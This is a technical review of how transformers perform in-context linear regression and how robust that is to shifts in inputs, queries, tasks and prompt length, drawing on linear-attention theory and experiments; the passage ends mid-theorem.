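# Robustness of in-context learning to distribution shift: what linear-regression theories of transformers predict and what experiments find

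## Regression prompts, reference methods and kinds of distribution shift

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Large language models do this routinely. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model will usually give the French for the fourth, even though the prompt never names the task. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training data. In-context learning is robust to distribution shift if a model that has learned to use one kind of prompt can still do so when the prompts change.

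Robustness to distribution shift is hard to study with ordinary text. Nobody can list all the tasks in a web-scale corpus, so it is hard to be sure that a test prompt lies outside it, and most prompts have no formula for the best possible answer. Much of the theory therefore uses linear regression, where researchers choose the exact distribution of training prompts and can use statistics to derive the best answer for comparison. The models are mostly transformers, the neural-network architecture behind current language models, but are far smaller than those models.

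### A prompt, and how to train on it

In a simple regression prompt, each input has two coordinates, and a hidden rule multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, then adds the results. The input (1, 0) has the output 2, and (0, 1) has the output −1. The prompt lists these two pairs and then a query, such as (3, 2), without its output. The right answer is 3·2 − 2·1 = 4.

In general, the inputs have d coordinates, and a prompt consists of M pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M) and a query. Each output is y = w·x plus noise of variance σ². The task vector w, here (2, −1), is fixed within a prompt but changes between prompts. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) still uses this noisy version as its standard set-up.

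Ordinary regression involves generalising from some inputs to other inputs of the same function. A regression prompt also involves generalising to a new function, even without distribution shift. If task vectors come from a continuous distribution, the one in a test prompt has never occurred in training, so the weights have to hold a procedure that turns examples into a function rather than a stored function. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, note that least squares can itself be viewed as an in-context learner, since it too takes a dataset and a query and returns a prediction. The transformer is unusual in that it learns its procedure through optimisation over prompts.

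Most later work copies the training procedure in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). For each training prompt, the procedure samples a new task vector from a standard Gaussian, samples the inputs, and computes the outputs. At every input, the transformer predicts the output from the pairs before it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of these predictions, so each prompt also trains the model on every shorter length. The model had 9.5 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts, after which its weights were frozen.

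The field started from the result that, on new task vectors from the same Gaussian, the transformer's predictions closely tracked least squares. With d = 20 and no noise, 20 examples determine w, so least squares makes no error from then on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Memorizing the task vectors seen in training cannot explain this accuracy. There were about 32 million of them, but they cover 20 dimensions so sparsely that using the best one for each test prompt would still leave an error of around 0.2, about 300 times the model's error after 40 examples.

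### Covariance

To understand what it would mean for a transformer to "do least squares", we need to describe how its inputs are spread, which the covariance matrix Λ does. For inputs that average to zero, the entry in row i and column j of Λ is the average product of coordinates i and j. If the first coordinate has standard deviation 2, the second has standard deviation 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then Λ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the inputs form an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the zeros are replaced with 1.8, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 and the ellipse becomes thin and tilted, with variance of about 4.8 in the direction of (2, 1) and only 0.16 at right angles to it. Examples drawn from this distribution provide a lot of information about the task vector along the long direction but, if the labels are noisy, little along the short one.

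When the input covariance Λ is the identity matrix I, the input distribution is isotropic, meaning the inputs spread equally in every direction. The task vectors have covariance C_train in training and C_test at test time.

### Least squares, ridge regression and Bayes-optimal prediction

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y, the estimate is

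ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In the OLS formula, Xᵀy sums each input times its output. Divided by M, it approximates Λw, the task vector distorted by the spread of the inputs. For w = (2, −1) and the first covariance matrix above, Λw = (8, −1). XᵀX divided by M estimates Λ, and its inverse removes the distortion. Both factors are computed from the prompt, so OLS does not require knowing the distribution of inputs or tasks in advance. One layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer layer, differs from OLS in this respect. With fewer than d examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest. If the prompt contained only the pair (1, 0) → 2, OLS would choose (2, 0) and predict 6 for the query (3, 2).

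Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

λ has to come from outside the prompt. With λ = 1 and both examples, the estimate is (1, −0.5) and the answer is 2, half the true value. This shrinkage adds error when the labels are exact but can help when they are noisy. If noise and task weights both have variance 1, a label of 2 is as likely to owe its size to the noise as to the task, so halving it is best on average.

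Bayes-optimal prediction makes that reasoning general. It starts from a prior, meaning a distribution over tasks known in advance. For any guess a, the expected squared error given the prompt equals the variance of y given the prompt plus the squared distance between a and the mean of y given the prompt. The guess affects only the second term, so the best guess is that mean. Since the noise averages to zero, the predictor amounts to the average of all possible task vectors, weighted by how plausible the prompt makes each of them, applied to the query. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, write it out for Gaussian tasks with mean zero:

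ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²C_train⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀy.

If the tasks are isotropic with variance τ² per coordinate, this is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression becomes OLS with the shortest-vector convention. OLS and ridge are therefore each Bayes-optimal for their own training distribution.

Other priors give quite different predictors. Suppose training had used only two task vectors, (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The Bayes-optimal predictor then averages the predictions of these two vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. On the two examples from the start, (2, 1) has a total squared error of 4 and (−1, 3) has 25, so with little noise the prediction for the query is close to 8, while the true value is 4. Further examples with isotropic inputs don't help, because (2, 1) still fits better than (−1, 3), even though both are wrong. On tasks that do come from these two vectors,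 however, this predictor beats OLS.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, checked which of these methods a trained transformer resembles by giving it and textbook methods the same prompts and measuring the squared gap between their predictions. With d = 8 and no noise, the gap to OLS stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, while the gaps to nearest-neighbour methods and a single step of gradient descent were clearly larger. With fewer than eight examples, which do not determine a unique solution, the transformer followed the shortest-vector solution. They then varied the noise and the task variance, and in every case the ridge penalty that best described the transformer was the Bayes-optimal σ²/τ². This result is more informative than the match with OLS alone because it ties the learned rule to the training distribution.

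The method a model most resembles also depends on the model's size. In noiseless problems, one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to OLS. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar et al., 2023) reports agreement with the Bayesian predictor at all prompt lengths and for a wide class of function families, so the pattern is not limited to linear functions.

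The usual definition of successful in-context learning covers only prompts from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues say that a model in-context learns a class of functions up to an error η if its expected error, taken over a fixed distribution of inputs and functions, gets arbitrarily close to η when the prompt is long enough. The optimality results of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also apply only to the training distribution. Two models can both reach the lowest possible training loss and still disagree on prompts that training never produces. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz note that a model's predictions on such prompts depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function.

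### Four kinds of shift

Garg and colleagues already tested their models on altered prompts, and Zhang and colleagues turned those tests into definitions.

Task shift means that the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. For example, *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) multiplies the weight vectors by 0.8 or 1.2 at test time. The term also covers a change in the type of function, such as nonlinear outputs for a model trained on linear ones.

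Under covariate shift, the inputs in the test prompts have a different distribution from those in the training prompts. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz give the example of a model that is trained on mostly positive inputs and then tested on negative ones.

In query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the examples in its prompt. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, the examples keep their training distribution while the query comes from a Gaussian with three times the standard deviation.

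Prompt-length shift is a difference between N, the number of examples in training prompts, and M, the number in test prompts. For instance, a model might train on prompts with 40 examples and be tested on prompts with 100.

The Bayes-optimal formula above contains C_train and σ² but not Λ, and it takes the prompt's inputs as given, so it remains the best rule under covariate shift, query shift and prompt-length shift. A transformer that does much worse than the formula when only the inputs change must have learned some other rule, one that agrees with the formula on typical training inputs but not elsewhere. Poor performance under task shift is weaker evidence of this, because task shift changes the best rule, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor for the training tasks may do badly. Extra label noise at test time also changes the best rule. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that a model trained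 without noise should then switch from OLS to ridge regression, which it had no opportunity to learn in training.

A rise in error is also weak evidence of failure by itself, because tripling the spread of a query multiplies the squared error of any fixed linear estimate, including OLS, by nine. It is more useful to compare the transformer's error with that of a reference method on the same prompts.

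### New tasks and improbable tasks

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines a shift as a test vector coming from a different prior than the training vectors, so a new task drawn from the training prior involves no shift. The paper also proves an error bound that stays controlled as long as the training and test distributions over tasks are close.

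The severity of a shift depends on how improbable the test tasks are under the training distribution. For example, standard Gaussian task vectors in 20 dimensions typically have a squared length of about 20. Scaling them by 1.2 raises this to about 29, and roughly one training vector in eleven is at least that long, so the shifted tasks look much like ordinary ones. Scaling by 3 raises it to about 180. Vectors that long have a positive probability under the training distribution, but it is below 10⁻²⁵, so no training run will ever sample one.

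The training distribution can also give some regions zero probability. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, draw training vectors of length 1 from a cap of the sphere, meaning all directions within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. Training therefore excludes vectors from the opposite side of the sphere, whereas a new vector from inside the cap comes from the region used in training.

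A Bayes-optimal predictor can recover a task vector from enough examples only if its prior gives some density, however small, to the region around that vector. Under a Gaussian prior, XᵀX grows with every example while the term σ²C_train⁻¹ stays fixed, so enough examples will recover even a very improbable task vector. With isotropic inputs and tasks, each of variance 1, and noise of variance 1, the estimate after fifty examples is shrunk by roughly 2 per cent, whether the true weights are near 1 or near 10. Under the cap prior, no number of examples is enough to recover a vector outside the cap, because the estimate is always an average over the cap. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the best possible estimate is the vector on the cap nearest to the true one.

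Actual transformers need not be Bayes-optimal for their training tasks, which may help them under distribution shift. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on few distinct tasks behave like the Bayesian predictor for those tasks and fail on new ones, while models trained on many depart from that predictor and solve new tasks. Goddard and colleagues distinguish between specialised and general-purpose solutions. Low error on familiar prompts is compatible with either a general regression method or one fitted to the training prompts, and a model may generalise under one kind of shift but not another. For example, it might handle any task vector but still have the covariance of its training inputs built into its weights.

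## The prediction rule that one layer of linear attention learns

The trained weights of a single-layer linear attention model encode the covariance of its training inputs. The model is simple enough that these weights have an exact formula, which gives its prediction on any prompt, including prompts absent from training.

### From the prompt to the prediction

An attention layer takes a matrix whose columns represent the items in a sequence, and updates each column with a weighted sum of the columns. Zhang and colleagues put each example in one column, with the input above its label, and put the query in the last column with a 0 where its label would go. Suppose the task vector is (2, −1) and a prompt has four examples followed by the query (3, 2). The prompt matrix E is then

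```
 2    2   −2   −2    3
 1   −1    1   −1    2
 3    5   −5   −3    0
```

The top two rows hold the inputs and the bottom row holds the labels. The right answer is again 4.

Standard attention computes a score for each pair of columns and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. With M examples, its output is

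E + P E (EᵀQE) / M.

The trained weights P and Q are square matrices with d + 1 rows. Q is the product of the usual key and query matrices and determines the scores. P is the product of the value and projection matrices and determines what each column contributes once it has a score.

The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, and only half of the weights can affect it. The bottom row of the output depends on P only through P's bottom row. The last column of E ends in 0, which cancels the last column of Q. Let v be the bottom-right entry of P, and A the top-left d × d block of Q. The other relevant entries, d in each matrix, are zero in the solution that training finds, which leaves

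ŷ = v · ((1/M) Σ y_i x_i)ᵀ A x_query.

The layer thus multiplies each label y_i by the score x_iᵀA x_query and averages the results. In the example, the average of y_i x_i is (8, −1). With v = 1 and A = I, the prediction would be 8·3 − 1·2 = 22, far from 4, so A has to correct for the spread of the inputs. Only the product vA matters, since doubling v and halving A leaves the prediction unchanged, so *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) treats the layer as a single d × d weight matrix applied to a summary of the prompt.

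Removing the softmax matters less when prompts are long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that a softmax layer trained on regression prompts gets arbitrarily close to the linear layer's limit if the prompts are long enough.

### What training finds

Zhang and colleagues prove what training does to these weights. In their set-up, the task vectors are isotropic with variance 1, the inputs are Gaussian with a fixed covariance Λ, the labels have no noise, and every training prompt has N examples. They train the model by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It reaches a global minimum of the training loss, where the model predicts

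ŷ = x_query · Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i, with Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I.

Here tr Λ, the trace of Λ, is the sum of the input variances. When N is large, Γ is close to Λ.

Γ arises because the model's weights are fixed while the inputs vary between prompts. Let S be the average of x_i x_iᵀ in one training prompt, which is that prompt's estimate of Λ. Without noise, the average of y_i x_i is exactly Sw, so the ideal matrix to multiply it by would be S⁻¹, but this differs between prompts. For isotropic tasks, the fixed matrix with the smallest average squared error is the mean of S times the inverse of the mean of S². The mean of S is Λ, and for Gaussian inputs the mean of S² is ΛΓ, so the best fixed matrix is Γ⁻¹. Because S fluctuates, the mean of S² is larger than Λ², so the model shrinks its predictions slightly.

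Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) independently found the same matrix in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They compare the trace term to a regulariser that is strongest when prompts are short and inputs have high variance. The term adds the same amount in every direction, so it shrinks low-variance directions the most.

The theorem depends on how training starts. The loss is not convex, because the prediction involves the product of v and A. If both started at zero, the gradient would also be zero and the weights would never change. Zhang and colleagues therefore start v at a small positive number s and A at s times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1, with every other weight at zero. Multiplying a random matrix by its transpose and rescaling the result to norm 1 gives a suitable matrix. The scale s must satisfy s²√d‖Γ‖ < 2, where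 ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. This start keeps v and A balanced in size throughout training, which the proof requires. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the theorem holds for other starting points.

The theorem also assumes unlimited training tasks. The loss averages over the distribution of task vectors and inputs, so memorizing particular tasks doesn't help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead fits a reduced version of the model to a finite batch of prompts, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) makes the number of distinct tasks a parameter.

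Other papers study less idealised training. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size also reaches a global minimum from a suitable starting point, in a variant of the model that outputs the task vector rather than a prediction. Merging the key and query matrices into Q leaves the possible predictions unchanged, but *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that models with merged and separate matrices can follow markedly different paths in training. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses separate matrices for inputs whose covariance is randomly rotated in each prompt. When two of the weights are held at a fixed size, the others grow in step with each other, and training descends the same loss as in the merged model but at a different speed.

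### A stored inverse and a computed one

The learned rule multiplies the average of y_i x_i, which is computed from the prompt and is roughly Λw, by Γ⁻¹, an approximation to Λ⁻¹ stored in the weights. OLS uses S⁻¹ instead of Γ⁻¹, so it computes both factors from the prompt.

One layer of linear attention can't compute the ridge estimate, which requires the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, because the layer can only form sums of simple products. For isotropic inputs and tasks with label noise, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that minimising the training loss amounts to bringing the layer's implied weight vector as close as possible to the ridge estimate. The trained layer therefore uses the best fixed substitute for the inverse.

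The substitute works well on prompts like those in training. Suppose Λ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the model was trained on prompts of 40 examples. Γ has 4.225 and 1.15 on its diagonal. In the four-example prompt above, S happens to equal Λ. The model divides the two entries of (8, −1) by 4.225 and 1.15, gets the weights (1.89, −0.87), and predicts 3.94. OLS divides them by 4 and 1, gets (2, −1), and predicts 4.

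In a random prompt, the sample covariance S usually differs from the true covariance. If S had 4.4 and 0.9 on its diagonal, the average of y_i x_i would be (8.8, −0.9) and the model would predict 4.68, while OLS would still predict 4 because it uses the inverse of S itself. These diagonal entries are only 10 per cent from their true values, whereas a sample variance from 40 random examples typically deviates by about 22 per cent. Even so, averaged over tasks and prompts of 40 examples, the model's squared error is only about 7 per cent of the error from always predicting zero.

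Such a model does not implement least squares. The difference matters when the input distribution changes, because a preconditioner that suits the training covariance may be "suboptimal or even harmful" under another, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

### Why longer test prompts do not remove all the error

Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed dimension and input covariance, the model's expected squared error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N². The 1/M part is sampling error from averaging y_i x_i over only M examples. The 1/N² part comes from the difference between Γ⁻¹ and Λ⁻¹, which is of order 1/N and becomes 1/N² when the error is squared.

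For isotropic inputs, their exact formula reduces to something simple. As a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, the expected error is

((d+1) / (N+d+1))² + ((d+1)/M) · (N / (N+d+1))².

With d = 20 and N = M = 40, this comes to 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer of Garg and colleagues, so one layer of linear attention is much worse at regression than that transformer.

Longer test prompts reduce only the second term of this formula. With unlimited examples, the average of y_i x_i would be exactly Λw, but the model would still multiply it by Γ⁻¹. For d = 20 and N = 40, the model would recover only 40/61 of the task vector, or about 66 per cent, and the remaining error would be 0.12. Training on prompts of 400 examples raises the recovered share to 95 per cent and cuts the remaining error to 0.0025.

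Γ⁻¹ is the best choice for prompts of the training length, so this shrinkage is not a failure of optimisation. On 40-example prompts, using Λ⁻¹ itself would give an error of 0.53 rather than 0.34, because it would pass on more of the sampling error. But unlike ridge regression, the model cannot shrink less when given more examples.

The problem is worse when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues bound the part of the error that never goes away by (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr Λ / N², where κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. Under their definition of in-context learning, one layer of linear attention learns linear functions only up to an error η of this size.

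### The rule as a step of gradient descent

When vA = αI, the same rule can be read as one step of gradient descent. Starting from zero, a step of size α on half the mean squared error over the examples in the prompt gives the weight vector α · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i, and linear attention makes the same prediction as a linear model with these weights. When the inputs are isotropic, training produces this form of vA, with α = N/(N+d+1).

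A plain gradient step does badly when the inputs are uneven. In the example it gives α(8, −1), so the first weight would need α = 1/4 and the second α = 1. Multiplying the gradient by Γ⁻¹ gives each direction a suitable step size. Such a matrix is called a preconditioner, so the trained layer carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

The first evidence for this account came from constructions and measurements. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave explicit weights that make one linear-attention layer perform a gradient step. This proves only that such weights exist, so they also trained a layer, mostly with 10 input dimensions and 10 examples per prompt, and compared it with a gradient step whose step size they had tuned. The two sets of predictions agreed almost perfectly on 10,000 new tasks. They then averaged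 the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, and the loss stayed the same. This is better evidence than matching predictions because it compares the weights themselves.

Akyürek and colleagues also gave constructions for a gradient step and for a ridge regression update that adds one example at a time. Both need several layers, and the ridge construction needs a hidden size proportional to d². They measured full transformers with softmax attention, to which the exact formula for Γ does not apply. They trained probes, small networks that recover a chosen quantity from a model's internal states. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. That order fits both constructions, but the models, unlike the constructions, encoded these quantities nonlinearly.

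In 2023, Ahn and colleagues proved that weights implementing a step preconditioned by Γ⁻¹ are a global minimum for one layer. Mahankali and colleagues proved a similar result with label noise, which lowers the step size but leaves the form of the rule unchanged. For uneven inputs, they assumed task covariance Λ⁻¹ rather than I, which makes the preconditioner proportional to Λ⁻¹ itself. They also proved that when nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks, generate the training labels, the minimum still implements one gradient step on a linear regression loss, provided that the inputs are isotropic and the distribution of functions is symmetric under rotations and sign changes. Of the three concurrent papers, only the one by Zhang and colleagues proves that training reaches the minimum.

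All of these results for linear attention assume that each input shares a column with its label, whereas a language model receives them as separate items. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on prompts with separate columns, and its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output for each input came to depend strongly on the next column, which suggests that the first layer copied each label into its input's column and the second did the regression. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

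The theory is weaker for deeper linear-attention models. Ahn and colleagues show that L layers with suitably restricted weights perform L preconditioned gradient steps. Their global-minimum result for two layers requires isotropic inputs and symmetric, restricted weights. For more layers, they mostly identify critical points, where the gradient is zero but the loss may not be at its minimum. In their experiments, a trained three-layer model had the predicted structure.

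Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained deeper models generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they call GD++ matched the models much better. It also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX, where γ is tuned. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most and makes the problem closer to isotropic. Unlike Γ⁻¹, this correction uses the inputs in the current prompt.

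### Second-order methods in deeper models

Gradient descent is a first-order method, since it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which for linear regression is XᵀX. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers are closer to second-order methods. They compare them with Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix, which repeatedly replaces an estimate B of the inverse with

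2B − B(XᵀX)B.

Starting from a guess of 0.1 for the inverse of 4, Newton's iteration gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. It uses only multiplication and subtraction, and each round squares the relative error. The number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with d = 20 and up to 40 examples. They fitted a new output layer to each internal layer to get predictions from it, then found the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors best matched that layer's errors. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

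Their most informative experiment used inputs with a condition number of 100, oriented differently in every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could suit them all. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This is good evidence that the deeper model gets its correction for curvature from the prompt.

The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, because BFGS, another fast optimiser, showed a similar layer-by-layer match. They prove by construction that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, but the construction uses a different form of attention from the trained model. It would also allow only four iterations in 12 layers, so it can't be how the trained model achieves the accuracy of 21 iterations.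 *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, in which two layers of linear attention perform one Newton step for matrix inversion. Neither construction shows that training would find such weights.

The first-order and second-order accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. GD++ already uses the prompt's curvature, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's iteration. In both accounts of deeper models, unlike in the one-layer theory, part of the correction for Λ comes from the prompt. However, Fu and colleagues trained and tested on the same distribution of covariances, so their experiment does not measure how well that correction works on covariances unlike those in training.

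## Changes in the inputs, the query and the prompt length

With long training prompts, the matrix Γ⁻¹ that a trained linear-attention layer stores is close to Λ⁻¹, the inverse of the training covariance. If the test prompt is also long but its inputs have covariance Λ′, the average of y_i x_i is close to Λ′w, and the prediction is close to

x_query · Λ⁻¹Λ′w.

This equals the true answer, x_query · w, for every task and query only if Λ′ = Λ.

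### Rescaled and reshaped inputs

Suppose every input in a test prompt is c times as large as in training. The labels y = w·x also grow by a factor of c, so each product y_i x_i and the layer's estimate of w grow by a factor of c². In the running example, the task vector is (2, −1) and the input variances are 4 and 1. Doubling the examples changes the average of y_i x_i from (8, −1) to (32, −4). The layer still divides by the training variances, 4 and 1, which gives the weights (8, −4) and a prediction of 16 for the query (3, 2), four times the right answer. OLS uses the new variances, 16 and 4, computed from the prompt, and still predicts 4.

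When the inputs are c times their training size, the layer's error is (c² − 1)², on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The error is 9 when the inputs double and 64 when they triple. Shrinking the inputs raises the error less, because the estimate shrinks towards zero. The error then stays below 1, and is 0.56 at half the training size.

The layer can also fail when the inputs change shape but not overall size. If the two variances swap, from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4, the estimate becomes (0.5, −4) and the prediction for (3, 2) is −6.5, which even has the wrong sign. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* gives the error on long prompts for any new covariance. For one layer it is

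tr[C_test (I − Λ⁻¹Λ′)ᵀ Λ′ (I − Λ⁻¹Λ′)].

The paper also rotates the test covariance away from the training covariance in steps, and the error rises with the angle at every depth considered. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model whose weights emulate Bayes-optimal ridge regression on the training distribution. One of the model's matrices is fitted to the training covariance, so the model is no longer optimal when the covariance changes.

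Garg and colleagues had already tried changes like these on their 12-layer transformer in 2022, before this theory existed. Its errors after 40 examples were:

| Scaling factor | Task vectors scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

OLS has no error in any of these cases. Zhang and colleagues see the transformer's errors on scaled inputs as the same failure they derived for one layer. The transformer does do worse on scaled inputs than on scaled tasks, as the one-layer rule would. But its errors on scaled inputs are only 0.043 and 0.58, where one layer's would be 9 and 64, so the larger model must get most of its correction for scale from the prompt.

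In another of their tests, all the examples in a prompt shared one pattern of signs (for instance, a positive first coordinate and a negative second one), while the query could have any signs. This makes the average product of two different coordinates about 0.64 or −0.64 instead of 0. One layer of linear attention would then overestimate the task vector 13-fold in one direction and recover only 36 per cent of it in the others, giving an error of about 7.7 on long prompts. The transformer's error was 0.004. Garg and colleagues conclude that the mismatch does not affect the model, which slightly overstates its robustness, since 0.004 is about seven times its usual error.

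The transformer performed less well on skewed inputs, whose variances along random directions fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, down to 1/400. It matched OLS for the first ten examples, but then its error levelled off, whereas OLS is exact from 20 examples onwards. The transformer still had less than half the error of a nearest-neighbour method in most cases. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies skewed inputs and noisy labels as the two settings from this study in which the transformer notably degrades. Fu and colleagues' transformer handled skewed inputs well, but it had also been trained on them.

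Garg and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters. Larger models were usually much more accurate on skewed inputs and on prompts with fixed signs, even where they gained little on ordinary prompts. Accuracy on scaled inputs showed no clear trend with model size.

In 2023, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the mean of the inputs instead. They trained on ten-dimensional isotropic inputs with mean zero, then tested with a mean of 2 or 4 in every coordinate. They chose such improbable inputs because they argued that models with equally low training loss would differ visibly only there. With a mean of 2, a typical input has a squared length of about 50, compared with 10 in training, and the one-layer rule would overestimate the task vector by a factor of 41 along the direction (1, …, 1). With a mean of 4, that factor would be 161.

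They compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with a simpler, set-based network, which computes features of each input-output pair, averages them over the prompt, and combines the average with the query. The order of the examples therefore cannot affect its answer, as in least squares. The set-based network learned from ordinary prompts, though less accurately than the transformers. With a mean of 2, the transformers got worse fairly gradually, while the set-based network became erratic. With a mean of 4, neither could learn from the examples. A model's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

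### A query unlike the examples

If only the query's distribution changes, the examples still have the training covariance (Λ′ = Λ), and the one-layer prediction on long prompts is x_query · w for any query, however large or unusual.

When training prompts have finite length, accuracy depends slightly on the query's direction. In the running example with N = 40, Γ has diagonal entries 4.225 and 1.15, so even with unlimited test examples the layer recovers 95 per cent of the first weight and 87 per cent of the second. For a query along the first coordinate, the remaining error is 0.3 per cent of the error from predicting zero, and for a query along the second it is 1.7 per cent. A shift towards directions that varied little in training therefore reduces accuracy, but much less than a change in the examples can.

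In a short prompt, the query can be orthogonal to every example. If the training inputs were isotropic, each example's score is a multiple of x_i · x_query, which is zero, so the prediction is zero. This is also the best possible prediction when the tasks are isotropic, because the examples contain no information about the task vector's component along the query. Garg and colleagues found the same behaviour in their transformer, whose error on such queries was close to 1, the lowest achievable.

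Zhang and colleagues state the zero prediction for orthogonal queries without requiring isotropic training inputs, but it needs that condition or a similar one. With the Γ above, a single example (1, 1) labeled 1, and the orthogonal query (1, −1), the layer predicts 1/4.225 − 1/1.15, or about −0.63.

At the other extreme, the query can repeat an example from the prompt. The Garg transformer then had an error of 0.001 with only ten examples, too few to determine the task. OLS also reproduces the known label, but one layer of linear attention generally would not, because its average also includes the other examples.

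Larger transformers have more trouble with large queries than the linear theory predicts. The Garg model's error rose little when the query was scaled by factors between one-sixteenth and two, and grew slowly outside that range. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) tested inputs further out, using 12-layer transformers trained on polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with single-number inputs between −1 and 1 and no label noise. As the inputs moved beyond this range, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, regardless of the true function or the examples in the prompt.

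They trace part of this to the way most transformers normalise their last internal vector, which limits its length, before converting it into a prediction. Naim and colleagues prove that this normalisation bounds the size of any prediction, so a transformer that uses it cannot keep following even a straight line as inputs grow. One layer of linear attention has no normalisation, and its prediction is exactly proportional to the query.

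Attention may also contribute. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position whose score is well above the others receives nearly all the weight. In a model trained on degree-1 polynomials, larger queries widened the gap between the two highest scores. Naim and colleagues estimate how many positions in the prompt the model is using by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared attention weights, which gives n when n positions share the weight equally. When the examples were ordinary but the queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's average fell to about 1.8.

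The evidence that these two mechanisms cause the failure is incomplete. Flattening the attention weights did not restore accuracy, whether it was done after training or from the start of training. A model trained without the final normalisation also failed, although that test enlarged the polynomials' coefficients rather than the inputs. The ceiling on predictions is proven and would remain in a larger model of the same design, but removing it is not enough to prevent the failure.

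Naim and colleagues also found that covariate shift hurt performance in a ten-dimensional nonlinear task, where they widened the range of the inputs without changing the function. So the difficulty with large inputs that Garg and colleagues found in 2022 extends beyond linear regression.

### Training on many covariances

A model trained on a single covariance gains little from learning to invert new ones, since a stored inverse does nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that varying the covariance between training prompts does not solve this problem for one layer of linear attention.

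In their theorem, each training prompt has its own diagonal covariance matrix, with independent random variances. Gradient flow from a suitable start again reaches a global minimum, at which the layer stores the matrix

(E[ΓΛ²])⁻¹ E[Λ²].

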